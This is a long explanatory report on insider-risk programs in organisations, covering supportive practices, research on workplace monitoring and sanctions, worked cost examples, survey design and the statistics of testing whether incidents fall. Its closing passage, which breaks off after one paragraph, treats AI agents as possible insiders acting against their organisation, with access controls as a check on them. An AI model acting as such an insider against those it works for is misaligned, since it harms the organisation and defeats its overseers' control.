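The employees who remain also notice how an employer handles a departure. Moore and colleagues note that employees judge an employer partly by how it treats their co-workers. Colleagues need to know that someone has left, so that they don't let the person back in or share secrets, but they don't need to know why. Gardner and colleagues offer a sample notice that ends "Please do not disclose confidential information to Joe Smith." That wording makes Joe Smith sound like a thief. A general reminder not to share confidential information with former employees would serve the same purpose.

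Gardner and colleagues want HR or a manager one level above the supervisor to conduct the exit interview. This gives the departing employee a chance to criticize the supervisor, and HR can use the answers when it next looks for weak spots.

All this advice comes from practitioners' experience. The Security Industry Association's *Employment Separation Termination Strategies* (2023) acknowledges "the absence of formal research into safe separations". The closest experimental support is Greenberg's study of theft after a pay cut. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Managing the Risk of Adverse or Involuntary Employee Separations at the HCHB*, a page for supervisors at its headquarters, concedes that nobody can predict with certainty how an individual will respond.

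### Training and rewarding supervisors

Employees experience most of these practices through their immediate supervisor. CERT's staff recommend changing supervisors' goals and incentives as well as training them. Even a well-trained supervisor will cancel the weekly conversations as soon as a deadline approaches if their bonus depends only on output.

Training should cover hard conversations that supervisors face, such as refusing a request, explaining a disappointing appraisal or hearing a complaint about themselves. Supervisors can practice these with each other. Skarlicki and Latham's fairness training for union leaders is a partial precedent.

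CERT's roadmap also suggests that mature programs measure managers by employee engagement. Tying bonuses directly to survey scores is risky because managers may pressure their staff to give good answers. It is safer to reward actions a senior manager can check, such as holding regular meetings, answering complaints on time and spreading unpopular shifts evenly.

### Failures to look for

Organizations often substitute perks for fairness because perks are easy to buy and don't require anyone to admit a mistake. CERT itself suggests relaxation spaces and discounts on a meditation service. Perks are the wrong remedy if employees use them but keep complaining about the same promotions and schedules.

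Surveys do harm when nobody acts on the results. Signs of this are falling response rates, the same comments year after year, and employees who can't name anything that changed. Managers should publish the main findings with a short list of what they will and won't fix, and why. An organization that isn't prepared to change anything should postpone the survey.

A good average survey score can hide problems in one unit. High turnover, sick leave or transfer requests in a single unit are reasons to look more closely, even if the overall score has gone up. Few responses may also be a sign of trouble, since people who are afraid of a supervisor may not answer.

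An assistance program can also fail without anyone noticing. Very low use may mean that employees have few problems, or that they think their supervisor would find out if they used it. HR can ask employees whether they would trust the service without asking whether they have used it.

### An invented example: a department of 200

Suppose a manufacturer has a technical department of 200 people. Its log for the past three years lists 11 incidents: seven mistakes, two cases of departing employees copying files, one use of a shared password by a former employee, and one with no known cause. Four of the seven mistakes happened in infrastructure operations, the unit that runs the servers, after someone had worked through the night.

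HR surveys the department on perceived support, using a scale from 1 to 5. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone answers.

| Unit | Employees | Average support |
|---|---|---|
| Product software | 70 | 4.0 |
| Hardware testing | 50 | 3.9 |
| Data analysis | 35 | 3.9 |
| Help desk | 25 | 3.8 |
| Infrastructure operations | 20 | 2.3 |
| Whole department | 200 | 3.8 |

The department's average looks healthy. But the 20 people who feel least supported also have administrator rights on every server.

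In group discussions, employees describe three problems. Management promised to review their job grades after a reorganization, then canceled the review without explanation. The same few people take most of the night calls. Complaints go to the supervisor who draws up the schedule, and the last three got no written answer.

The department head rejects a $1,000 bonus for everyone. It would cost $200,000, 90% of which would go to people who already feel fairly well supported, and it wouldn't fix the schedule. The head also rejects a meditation app because nobody complained about a lack of ways to relax.

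Instead, the head apologizes to the unit for canceling the review, sets a new date, and adopts the measures below. Costs are calculated at $60 per person per hour.

| Measure | Calculation | First-year cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the grade review | 4 people move up at $8,000 each | $32,000 |
| Rotate night calls and give half a day off after each | 150 calls × 4 hours × $60 | $36,000 |
| Send complaints to a manager outside the unit | 6 complaints × 15 hours × $60 | $5,400 |
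| Hold a half-hour individual meeting every two weeks | 20 people × 26 meetings × 1 hour of combined time × $60 | $31,200 |
| Train the unit's two supervisors | Trainer's fee and supervisors' time | $7,000 |
| Total | | $111,600 |

Reducing insider risk doesn't justify this expense on its own. Under the assumptions of CERT's simulation, halving serious incidents was worth about $150 per employee a year, or $30,000 for this department. The other $81,600 has to come from ordinary benefits, such as lower turnover. Five of the unit's 20 people left last year. If three fewer leave next year and each replacement costs $30,000, the department saves $90,000 and the plan roughly pays for itself. If only one fewer leaves, the plan costs more than it saves, unless better-rested administrators also cause fewer expensive outages. In that case, the head could save $16,800 by making the individual meetings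 monthly.

None of these measures would have stopped the former employee with the shared password, so the department also changes its shared passwords and will change them again whenever an administrator leaves.

After six months, the head checks whether the night calls are evenly spread, whether the grade review happened on time and whether complainants got written answers. Complaints will probably have increased, because people in the unit now have a reason to make them.

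## Combining support with monitoring and sanctions

Programs still need controls because better treatment has little effect on insiders such as planted workers and recruited spies. The National Insider Threat Task Force's minimum standards also require US agencies to monitor user activity on classified networks.

In 2016, Moore and colleagues at CERT also called controls necessary and objected only to their excessive use. Critics of workplace monitoring take a similar view. Chase Thiel, a University of Wyoming business professor, is known for research showing that monitoring can backfire, but he and his co-authors also say that monitoring can prevent accidents and improve performance when used well, according to Advisory Board (2022). The remaining dispute is over how much to monitor and punish, and how to do it without creating new grievances.

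### How a program could make its own problem worse

In a 2015 report, *Effective Insider Threat Programs: Understanding and Avoiding Potential Pitfalls*, CERT described how insider threat programs can go wrong. Gardner and colleagues summarize five pitfalls. A program can interfere with whistleblowing, strain relations between managers and staff, or lose management's interest. Program members or others can also misuse it, deliberately or accidentally.

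Strained relations between employees and the program matter most here, because employees who think it is trying to catch them out may hide what they do, game the system or stop reporting worrying behavior by colleagues. Losing those reports is probably the most harmful of these effects, since co-workers sometimes know about an attack before any software could detect it.

The 2015 report was a preliminary investigation. Three years later, the CERT National Insider Threat Center still advised organizations to consider these side effects "until empirical evidence is available". The warnings were plausible, but CERT had not tested them.

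Psychologists have several explanations for why monitoring might increase misconduct. One is reactance, the urge to restore a freedom someone has taken away. An engineer who could always use a personal USB drive may resent a new ban more than a recruit who never had the option, and may look for a way around it. Another is negative reciprocity, in which employees who see monitoring as a sign of distrust may respond in kind.

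Thiel thinks monitored employees, even those who aren't angry, come to feel that whoever is watching is responsible for their conduct, so their own moral standards restrain them less. CERT's summaries of the 2015 report don't include this explanation, although it leads to the same warning.

### What studies of monitoring have found

In *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples of people who worked with or without electronic monitoring.

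| Outcome | Average correlation with monitoring | 95 percent confidence interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | -0.10 | -0.16 to -0.04 | 16 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 34 |
| Performance | -0.01 | -0.06 to 0.03 | 32 |
| Counterproductive work behavior | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 | 11 |

Monitored employees were slightly less satisfied and more stressed, performed no better, and misbehaved a little more. Monitoring's correlation with misconduct is less than half as strong as that of perceived support. Under the same bell-curve calculation used for support, about 53 percent of the more heavily monitored half of a workforce would be in the worse-behaved half.

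The correlation also varies widely between studies. Siegel and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and misconduct has a standard deviation of 0.16 around its average of 0.09. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, monitoring is associated with less misconduct in about 29 percent of settings. The average is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen at any one company.

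The correlation is also weak evidence that monitoring causes misconduct. Only one of the misconduct studies took place in a laboratory, and most field studies in the review compared people who were already monitored to different degrees. Employers often install monitoring because they have a theft problem, which would produce a positive correlation even if the monitoring reduced theft.

*Stripped of Agency*, by Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, combines a survey with an experiment. In the survey of more than 100 US employees, those under monitoring reported more misconduct, such as working slowly on purpose and stealing office equipment, but their employers may have introduced monitoring because of existing misconduct. To address this problem, the researchers recruited about 200 more employees, told half of them that they would work under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to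 cheat. The people who expected surveillance cheated more. Because the researchers decided who was monitored, a prior cheating problem can't explain the difference.

The experiment shows that monitoring can cause misconduct, at least in a short task with low stakes, but not that it makes anyone more likely to steal trade secrets. Thiel's definition of deviance, as he told BRINK News, ranges from sabotage and theft to being late for work, and the minor acts are much more common.

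### Evidence that monitoring and sanctions work

The best evidence for monitoring comes from *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015), which studied 392 restaurants belonging to five firms that adopted software for detecting theft by staff. The restaurants started using it at different times, so the researchers could compare those that already had it with those that didn't yet. Theft that the software could identify fell by roughly a fifth, and revenue rose by about 7 percent. Most of the change came from existing employees behaving differently, not from replacing dishonest ones.

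This study improves on most of those in the meta-analysis because it measured theft from sales records instead of self-reports and followed the same restaurants before and after the change. But some servers may have switched to kinds of theft that the software couldn't detect. The thefts were also small and frequent, so a server had many chances to get caught, whereas someone who copies a customer database may need to do it only once.

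Trang and Brendel (2019) pooled studies of deterrence and compliance with information-security policies and found that sanctions reduce violations overall. The effect was stronger for malicious violations than for other kinds, which is a good reason to keep credible penalties for theft and sabotage.

In a meta-analysis of 95 papers on security compliance, Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot (2019) found that employees' attitudes and personal norms predicted compliance better than punishment did. Most research in this field relies on people's own reports of what they intend to do or how they have behaved, so it doesn't show how many real incidents a tougher penalty would prevent.

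### When monitoring is likely to backfire

The restaurant software examined the same transactions through which servers stole, so it made theft more likely to be caught. Servers could also still earn more in tips honestly, by selling more. In Thiel's experiment, people knew someone was watching them but still had a chance to cheat. One plausible explanation is that monitoring works when employees expect it to catch a specific kind of misconduct, and backfires when it makes them feel watched without making misconduct much riskier. However, the two studies differ in many other ways, and nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

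Monitoring is probably worse for employees when it is tied to their performance. In the review by Siegel and colleagues, monitoring had a correlation of -0.25 with job satisfaction when employees also had performance targets, and -0.08 when they didn't. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. The result for feedback is clearer. Monitoring had a correlation of 0.27 with stress when the system gave employees feedback on their work, and -0.02 when it didn't. There were too few studies to check whether targets or feedback also affect misconduct.

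Thiel told Cowboy State Daily that most people in his research reacted badly to monitoring, particularly when employers used it punitively (*Monitoring Workers A Growing Trend, But Wyoming Researcher Finds It Often Backfires*, 2022). *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, an article by Thiel's team reposted by EQ Consultants, reports that monitored employees who felt fairly treated were less likely to lose their sense of responsibility, though the researchers still expect monitoring to weaken it somewhat.

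Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found that workers had more positive attitudes where organizations monitored more transparently and less invasively. However, Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes a 2017 study by Holt, Lang and Sutton in which people considered companies with high levels of monitoring less ethical, even when the companies gave the usual justifications.

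Most of this research is about performance monitoring, often in call centers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Work Surveillance* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), a version of the same meta-analysis, puts monitoring that protects people and organizations from harm in a separate category. Insider-risk monitoring belongs in that category. Employees may resent it less than a system that counts their keystrokes, but only if they believe security is its real purpose.

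A program can also reduce how much it needs to monitor by limiting access. If 200 people can export the customer database, the program has to examine exports by all 200. If the company cuts that number to six, the program can monitor those six closely and stop checking the other 194 for exports. Removing access can cause reactance too, so managers should explain the change and make exceptions for people who need the data.

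The right mix of support and controls depends on the workplace. Gardner and colleagues suggest that organizations that rely on creativity need a larger share of supportive practices, especially if their staff could easily find other jobs, while more regimented ones may do well with mostly controls. This is sensible advice, but they cite no test of it.

### Pairing each control with a supportive practice

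CERT's staff recommend "defense bundles", in which a supportive practice offsets the side effects of a security control. To test a bundle properly, researchers would have to compare the security control alone with the security control plus the supportive practice. They would also need a group with only the supportive practice, since it might work just as well without the security control.

#### Monitoring with job autonomy

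Job autonomy is the freedom to decide how to do one's work. A company might log every command its database administrators run, but let them choose their own tools, schedule maintenance and decide how to fix a fault. The administrators lose some privacy but keep control over the parts of the job they care about.

CERT's staff cite a 2016 study suggesting that empowerment reduces the dissatisfaction that monitoring causes. Thiel's finding about fairness is similar, though fairness and autonomy are different. These findings provide some evidence that good treatment changes how people react to monitoring, but no study appears to have tested whether giving monitored employees more autonomy reduces theft or sabotage.

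Support and monitoring can also conflict. Siegel and colleagues note that simple, repetitive work is easier to monitor, so a company may be tempted to standardize jobs to make its alerts more accurate. That would remove the autonomy meant to compensate for the monitoring. Before writing the alert rules, security staff should ask the administrators which unusual-looking activities are routine in their work.

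#### Sanctions with confidential grievance procedures

Someone who receives a penalty should be able to contest it through the kind of grievance procedure described earlier, both to catch mistaken penalties and to make correct ones easier to accept.

CERT's staff say that research demonstrates the benefit of this approach, but the source they cite, Lawrence and Robinson (2007), is a theoretical article. Lawrence and Robinson predict that milder or more supportive uses of organizational power will cause less frustration, and therefore less deviance. They did not test this prediction, so this pairing has the weakest evidence of the three.

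One of CERT's cases shows how a grievance procedure can fail. A lead software engineer at a government agency learned that managers planned to outsource his project, demote him and cut his pay. He deliberately made the code hard to read, filed a grievance and went on leave. The agency denied the grievance, and he resigned, taking an encrypted copy of the source code and deleting the only other one. The agency could not fix bugs in the software, a safety-related system already in use. He did not give up the encryption key for nine months.

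The case file doesn't record whether the agency heard him fairly or explained its decision. Even if it did both, he might still have been angry, because he was about to lose pay and status. A second copy of the code, kept by someone else, would have prevented most of the damage. Before announcing a serious penalty, an organization should secure whatever the employee could destroy, and keep it secure until after any appeal.

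Penalties also have to be consistent. The CERT National Insider Threat Center warns that unclear or unevenly enforced rules breed resentment, and that managers must follow them too. A penalty can't deter employees who don't know the rule, and it will seem unjust to them. In several of the center's cases, employees took work they had created to a new job without realizing that it belonged to their employer, and were surprised when they were arrested.

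#### Investigations that look for innocent explanations

Investigators who suspect someone tend to notice whatever fits the suspicion. CERT's third bundle requires them to also look for evidence against it. If an engineer downloads ten times as many files as usual, for example, the investigator could write down two or three harmless explanations before pulling more logs, such as a new assignment or a move to another laptop, and what evidence would support each.

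An investigation can seriously harm an innocent person. Gardner and colleagues point out that nobody can fully retract an allegation, because coworkers who heard about it will remember it even if the investigation clears the suspect. Investigators should therefore keep the inquiry confidential and tell as few people as possible.

CERT's staff cite 1985 work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as their evidence. In one experiment he published that year, participants read an essay and judged what its writer really believed. They tended to assume that the writer agreed with the essay, even when they knew the writer had not chosen the position. Participants who expected to justify their judgment made this mistake less, but only if they learned of the requirement before reading the essay.

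This supports telling investigators at the start that they will have to defend their reasoning to a reviewer, since announcing the review at the end may be too late. But judging essays is very different from reading access logs, and the experiment measured accuracy, not how fairly treated the suspects felt. No one has tested whether the pairing reduces grievances in real investigations. It is still worth adopting because it takes little effort and should make the findings more accurate, whatever its effect on morale.

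### Risks of supportive practices

CERT's staff acknowledge that supportive practices can also increase insider risk. One danger is giving people more autonomy than they have shown they can handle. A junior administrator who gets full rights on every server as a sign of trust can delete a production database by accident. It is safer to expand rights in stages, as the administrator shows the necessary skill, and to require a second person's approval for commands that can't be undone.

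Skilled people can also have too much autonomy. In another CERT case, a government network administrator had built the network himself, was the only person with its passwords, and refused to authorize any other administrators. After he had a conflict with a co-worker, managers moved him to a different project. He refused to hand over the passwords, which locked the government out of its main network for almost two weeks. The incident cost between $200,000 and $900,000.

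The administrator said he had followed standard security practice, and he eventually gave the passwords to the one official he trusted. He may have been making excuses or sincerely believed he was protecting the network from his managers. Either way, the organization had let one employee's judgment replace its rules. If managers had insisted on a second administrator from the start, they would not have had to take the network away from him later.

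Strong identification might encourage some leakers, and a second danger is that it leads employees to break rules on the organization's behalf. A salesperson might send confidential customer data to a partner to save an important contract, or an engineer might hide a breach to protect the company's reputation. Psychologists call this unethical pro-organizational behavior. Umphress, Bingham and Mitchell (2010) found that employees who identified strongly with their organization were more willing to act this way if they also believed strongly in returning favors.

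That finding complicates CERT's theory, which relies on both identification and reciprocity. It isn't a reason to treat employees worse, but a program that measures only theft and sabotage could miss an increase in well-intentioned violations. Managers can reduce the risk by penalizing these violations even when they are profitable, and by praising employees who lose a sale because they followed the rules. If the manager quietly rewards the salesperson for saving the contract, the rest of the team will learn that loyalty matters more than the policy.

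### An invented example: two monitoring designs

Suppose an engineering company with 1,000 employees wants to log file transfers, USB drive use and administrator commands. It is considering two designs that collect the same data on the same people, use the same alert rules and keep the logs for 90 days. Either design would lead to about 30 interviews a year, and 26 of those 30 employees would turn out to have done nothing wrong.

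| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A sentence in the handbook says the company may monitor its systems | A one-page notice lists what the company logs, who can see it and for how long, and supervisors explain it |
| Purpose | Any business purpose, including appraisals | Security only, so managers can't use the logs to judge productivity |
| Appeal | The investigator's finding is final | Employees can see the records used against them, correct errors and appeal to someone outside the program |

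Design B costs more to run. At $60 an hour, the yearly costs might be:

- **Notice:** 1,000 people × 15 minutes = $15,000
- **Requests to see or correct records:** 50 requests × 3 hours = $9,000
- **Appeals:** 10 appeals × 20 hours = $12,000

The total is $36,000. If a serious incident costs $1 million, as in CERT's simulation, Design B pays for itself by preventing 0.036 incidents a year, or one every 28 years. That is 12 percent of the 0.3 incidents a year expected under the simulation's assumptions for a company of this size.

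The security chief objects that the notice will help thieves avoid detection. If this leads to one extra serious incident every 20 years, at an average cost of $50,000 a year, Design B would have to prevent 0.086 incidents a year, or 29 percent of the total, which is much harder to believe. The company can reduce this cost by telling employees which activities it logs but not what triggers an alert. The notice can also say that the company may, with a lawyer's approval, investigate an individual without warning.

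The objection also leaves out the notice's deterrent effect. Fear of getting caught deters only people who know they might be caught, and few employees will remember one sentence in a handbook. Even someone who doubts that kindness prevents theft therefore has a reason to prefer a clear notice.

Gardner and colleagues suggest that random audits can hide the reason for requesting data about a suspect. Under Design B, the company should run real random audits and say so in the notice. If employees discovered that the audits were mainly a pretext, they would have good reason to doubt the rest of the notice.

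Design A would be hard to defend for use with staff in the European Union, where the General Data Protection Regulation requires organizations to process personal data transparently and for specified purposes, and gives people the right to correct inaccurate data.

Elsewhere, the company should still choose Design B. The research on attitudes supports it, and the appeals should correct some mistakes before they ruin a career. But no study has compared the number of insider incidents under two such designs, so the 12 percent is a target rather than a forecast. If the company can't afford all of Design B, it should at least adopt the rule against using the logs in appraisals, which costs almost nothing and removes one of the most likely reasons employees would resent the monitoring.

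## Measuring support and testing whether incidents fall

Supportive practices can reduce insider risk only if employees notice them and then do less harm. An organization can check fairly well whether employees notice the practices by surveying them. It is much harder to check whether employees then do less harm, because a single organization almost never has enough serious incidents to reveal a change.

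### Which questionnaire to use

The standard support questionnaire has 36 items, which is a lot for employees to answer every year. In *The Survey of Perceived Organisational Support*, Worley, Fuqua and Hellman (2009) compared it with three shorter versions, using answers from 266 employees of an American community college.

| Number of items | Internal consistency | Correlation with the full version |
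|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.96 | – |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Internal consistency measures how well the answers to different items agree, with a maximum of 1. The short versions correlate with the full version partly because they reuse its items. Worley and colleagues recommend the eight-item version and see no good reason to use the three-item one.

The eight-item version has also been consistent in other studies, with an average consistency of 0.88 across 36 studies and 21,394 people (Bardhoshi, 2026, *IMRF Grant Report*). The report's typical scores are meant for human-service workers such as school counselors, so a software company would do better to compare its results with its own earlier ones.

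People's scores change a good deal over time. In three of the studies, 688 people answered twice, about two years apart on average, and their two scores correlated at only 0.54. Some of that change reflects real changes at work and some is noise. If scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 and the same correlation between surveys, the average for a 20-person unit can drift by 0.4 points when nothing at work has changed. A rise from 3.6 to 3.8 in a team that small is therefore weak evidence of improvement. For 1,000 employees, the comparable drift is only about 0.06 points.

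### The end of the US federal survey

CERT's roadmap recommends that US federal agencies start with the annual Federal Employee Viewpoint Survey (FEVS), but that advice is out of date. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) ran the survey until it canceled the 2025 edition. In July 2026 OPM's director announced that it would no longer run the survey (Kupor (2026), in *Annual Employee Survey Administration Requirements*), and a final rule made this official in the fall. Each agency must now run its own survey, with ten core questions, by the end of the calendar year, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Federal employee viewpoint survey ends* (2026).

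The ten questions are a poor substitute for a support scale. The version in OPM's *Employee Survey Playbook* (2026) covers topics such as feedback from supervisors, recognition of good performance and what happens to poor performers. One question, on whether employees can report a suspected violation without fear of reprisal, is directly useful to an insider-risk program. None asks whether the organization values its employees' work or cares about their well-being. Agencies may add such items, but each addition must go through a paperwork review.

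Outside surveys can't fill the gap for a single agency. The Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that works on federal management, ran a survey in November and December 2025. About 11,000 people responded, compared with roughly 500,000 for the FEVS, according to FedManager's *Federal Workforce Morale Tumbles in New Survey as OPM Questions Data*. The Partnership warns against comparing its results directly with earlier FEVS results. An agency that wants a baseline from before 2025 should therefore repeat some of the old questions word for word, though a change in who runs the survey could still affect the answers.

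### Anonymity and reporting by unit

An anonymous survey may make people more candid because nobody can connect answers to names, but someone can answer twice or pick the wrong unit. Sending each person a unique link prevents duplicates and lets analysts compare the same person's answers over time, but it also creates a record of who gave which answers, which somebody could misuse. CERT's roadmap suggests that mature programs hire a third party to collect the answers. If the organization uses unique links, the third party should keep the list that connects the links to names, and the contract should forbid handing it over.

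OPM reports that vagueness about who can see survey answers is one of the most common causes of low participation. Being clear about this is awkward for federal agencies, because they must send individual responses to the ten core questions to OPM and the White House budget office, without names but with a unit code.

Results by unit are the most useful part of the survey, but answers from a small unit are easy to trace to individuals. OPM advises agencies to withhold results for any group with fewer than ten respondents. Between 2020 and 2024, FEVS response rates ranged from 34 to 44 percent. At those rates, a unit needs about 23 to 30 employees to reach ten responses, so the 20-person infrastructure unit in the earlier example would usually be too small to report on. HR could combine it with a similar unit or hold group discussions instead.

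Withholding one unit's average is also useless if readers can work it out from other published figures. If a department publishes its overall average, the averages of four of its five units, and the number of respondents in all five, anyone can calculate the fifth unit's average.

Statisticians can give more weight to survey answers from groups that respond less, such as field staff, but this doesn't help if the angriest people in every group don't respond.

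### Why survey answers should never identify suspects

Looking up who gave the lowest scores would be an inefficient way to find offenders. Suppose a 1,000-person organization has 0.3 serious incidents a year, the rate in CERT's simulation, and all of them come from the 100 employees who feel least supported. The second assumption is far more favorable than the research justifies, but even then, a program that investigated all 100 people every year would conduct more than 300 investigations for each offender it found.

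The organization would also lose its best way to find bad management, because employees who heard about the investigations would give safe answers or none. It should therefore put in writing the rule that keeps individual answers from the insider-risk office, and the survey's introduction should state any exception, such as a threat of violence in a comment.

### Three years without an incident

Executives will naturally judge a program by its incidents. At 0.3 a year, though, a 1,000-person organization should expect only 0.9 incidents in three years. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of having none is e raised to the power of minus the expected number:

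e^(−0.9) = 0.41

A program with no effect would therefore go three years without an incident 41 percent of the time. A program that halved the incident rate would do so 64 percent of the time (e^(−0.45)). After three years without an incident, someone who initially thought these two possibilities equally likely should be only 61 percent confident that the program works.

A program that halves incidents still has a 36 percent chance of at least one serious incident in three years, and executives might mistake that bad luck for failure and cancel the program.

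Waiting longer helps, but very slowly. If a program had no effect, an organization would still go ten years without an incident about 5 percent of the time, so ten years without one would be reasonably good evidence that the program works. But even if the program halved the incident rate, the organization would go that long without an incident only 22 percent of the time, and few executives or supervisors will stay in their jobs long enough to see the result.

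Organizations often start a program just after a serious incident. If an organization averages 0.3 serious incidents a year and has two in one year, the next year will probably be much better whatever it does. The program will then get credit for an improvement that would have happened anyway.

### How large a real test would have to be

A proper test compares organizations that adopt supportive practices with similar ones that don't. The standard approximation for the number of organization-years needed in each group is:

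n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the yearly incident rates without and with the practices. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The sum of the rates represents random variation, which is larger when incidents are more common. For a fall from 0.3 to 0.15:

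n = 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.0225 ≈ 157

That means about 53 organizations in each group for three years, or 106 in total. Smaller effects take far longer to detect, because the formula squares the difference between the rates.

| True reduction in incidents | New yearly rate | Organization-years in each group |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.15 | 157 |
| One third | 0.20 | 392 |
| One fifth | 0.24 | 1,176 |

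A reduction of one third was an optimistic estimate for ordinary misconduct, so 157 is close to a best case. The formula also assumes that every organization in a group has the same underlying rate. In practice these rates differ, so a test that assigned whole organizations to groups would need to be even larger.

### Pooling organizations

No single organization of 1,000 people can run this test, but a group of them might. CERT's 2016 survey drew on an information-sharing group with about 90 members. If all of them took part, each had 1,000 employees, and a random half adopted the practices, each half would reach 157 organization-years in about three and a half years. However, only 25 members answered the survey, and a trial would take much more effort.

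The members would have to agree on what counts as a serious incident before the test began and report every one to someone they all trusted, including those they would rather keep quiet. They should also be assigned by lot, because organizations that volunteer to treat people better are probably better managed already, so comparing them with the rest would exaggerate the benefit.

A very large employer could run the test alone. At 1,000 people per organization, 157 organization-years equal 157,000 employee-years. A company with 100,000 employees could randomly assign units containing half of them to the new practices and finish in a little over three years.

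Osterritter suggests future research on "digital twins" of organizations, detailed computer models built from an organization's own data, to study how policy changes might affect insider risk. A digital twin could show which teams a new shift pattern would affect. But like CERT's simulation, it would have to assume how strongly support affects sabotage.

### Introducing practices in stages

Smaller organizations can still learn something by staggering the start. They can draw lots to decide which units begin this year and which begin next year, then compare the two groups in the meantime. Every unit eventually gets the new practices, and events that affect everyone, such as a hiring freeze, won't be mistaken for an effect of the program. The restaurant study of theft-detection software also used staggered start dates, although the researchers didn't choose them.

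The number of units matters as well as the number of employees. With six units, there are 20 ways to choose three to go first, so the three early units would have the three best results by luck 1 time in 20. With eight units split evenly, the chance that the four early units would have the four best results by luck is 1 in 70. With four units, the equivalent chance is 1 in 6, so even that result would be very weak evidence.

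Staggering the rollout has drawbacks. Employees talk, so people in the later units may resent waiting, which would make the early units look better by comparison. Supervisors who move between units take their training with them. Making a unit with a serious, known grievance wait for a lottery would also be wrong. Managers should fix that problem at once and leave the unit out of the test.

Above all, staggering doesn't make incidents more common. The whole organization still has 0.3 incidents a year, so the comparison needs an outcome that happens more often.

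### More frequent outcomes

| Outcome | What it can stand for | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived support | Whether employees noticed the practices | Fear of being identified, low response |
| Policy violations | Everyday carelessness and rule breaking | Changes in rules, monitoring or reporting |
| Grievances | Whether people use the complaint procedure | Greater trust, which raises the number |
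| Regretted departures (people the organization wanted to keep) | Retention, and how many former employees might hold a grudge | The job market and pay elsewhere |

Changes in even these outcomes can take years to detect. Suppose the organization finds 30 policy violations a year and introduces the practices in half of its workforce. By the same formula, detecting a fall of one half would take about three years, and detecting a fall of one fifth would take more than 20. One careless person may commit ten violations, so analysts should count the people involved as well as the violations.

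Chance makes results harder to interpret in small units. In the invented infrastructure unit, five of 20 people left in one year, and the plan would pay for itself if only two left the next year. If the plan had no effect and each person still had a one-in-four chance of leaving, two or fewer would leave about 9 percent of the time. The department head could reasonably continue the plan after such a result but shouldn't call it proof that the plan worked.

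Grievance counts are the hardest of these outcomes to interpret, since a better procedure brings in more complaints at first. An organization can learn more by tracking how many complaints get an answer on time, how many decisions change, and whether the same complaint keeps coming back.

These outcomes can stand in for serious harm only if whatever reduces the minor problem also reduces the major one. As with the misconduct surveys, this is more plausible for sabotage than for espionage, since a recruited spy may follow every minor rule to avoid attention. The minor problem could even shrink while the major one grew, if better retention kept a resentful administrator on staff for another year. Fewer violations are a good reason to keep a practice that costs less than the violations did, but they don't show how many thefts of trade secrets it prevented.

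The organization should choose one main outcome and write it down before the program starts. If it tests five independent outcomes, each at the 5 percent level, a program with no effect has a 23 percent chance of appearing to improve or worsen at least one.

### When better reporting makes the numbers worse

A recorded count depends on how much happens and on how much of it comes to light. Supportive practices are supposed to change both. Suppose employees make 100 security mistakes a year and report 30 of them. The organization then stops punishing honest mistakes and lightens workloads. Mistakes fall to 80, but employees now report half of them:

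Before: 100 × 0.30 = 30 recorded

After: 80 × 0.50 = 40 recorded

Recorded incidents rose by a third, while the true number fell by a fifth. Managers who reward units for low counts would penalize this unit for reporting honestly, and its employees would soon stop reporting incidents again. The opposite error is just as easy to make, because a program that relaxes its monitoring will record fewer violations even if behavior has not changed.

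Analysts can separate a change in incidents from a change in reporting by measuring one of them independently. To measure incidents, they could check the same number of randomly chosen file transfers every quarter, by the same rules, regardless of what anyone reports. To measure reporting, they could use simulated phishing emails (fake scam messages that the company sends to its own staff), because the company knows how many it sent. If employees report 22 percent of them instead of 12 percent, willingness to report has probably improved, though reporting a suspicious email is much easier than reporting a colleague. Analysts could also record how long employees take to report real mistakes, because a file sent to the wrong person does less damage if someone recalls it within the hour.

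### Published measures of program effectiveness

The field has no standard way of judging insider-risk programs, according to INSA's *New Paper Addresses InTP Effectiveness Metrics* (2022), which announced a white paper by the association's insider-threat subcommittee. Some practitioners quoted in that paper, *Measuring the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Programs*, say they have no measures at all. One practitioner hopes that training keeps people out of trouble and encourages them to report, "but we've had no reports." The lack of reports could mean that nothing has gone wrong or that nobody is speaking up, and program staff can't tell which.

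INSA recommends measures that fit each organization's mission and resources. One type, operations-based measurement, tracks a program's processes and activities so that managers can improve them. An example would be the average time between a tip and a decision. *Insider Threat Metrics and Measures of Effectiveness* (2017), from CERT's parent, the Software Engineering Institute, advises programs to draw measures from human resources, legal, physical security, information technology and information security. Including human resources suits positive deterrence well, because HR already holds the figures on turnover and complaints.

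The National Insider Threat Task Force's *InTP Maturity Framework* (2018) identifies elements beyond the minimum standards that should make a federal agency's program more effective. An agency can use it to find gaps. But a program can be mature in this sense, with trained analysts and quick decisions, while the workforce grows angrier every year.

These process measures are still useful, because a practice can't reduce harm if managers never carry it out. If support hasn't risen after a year, they help show whether supervisors skipped the meetings or held them without improving support. To learn whether harm fell, the program also needs a comparison group and a count of incidents that doesn't depend on who chooses to report them. The restaurant study had both, but it evaluated a control rather than a supportive practice. An employer could use the same design to test a supportive practice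 by training supervisors at some sites a year before others and auditing the same kinds of transactions at every site throughout.

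## Whether AI agents respond to treatment as employees do

Some security specialists now treat AI agents as insiders. This works well enough for controls, because revoking an agent's access to customer records protects them whatever the agent was trying to do. Positive deterrence depends much more on why an insider acts, and the reasons may be very different for trained software than for employees.

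### How AI agents came to count as insiders

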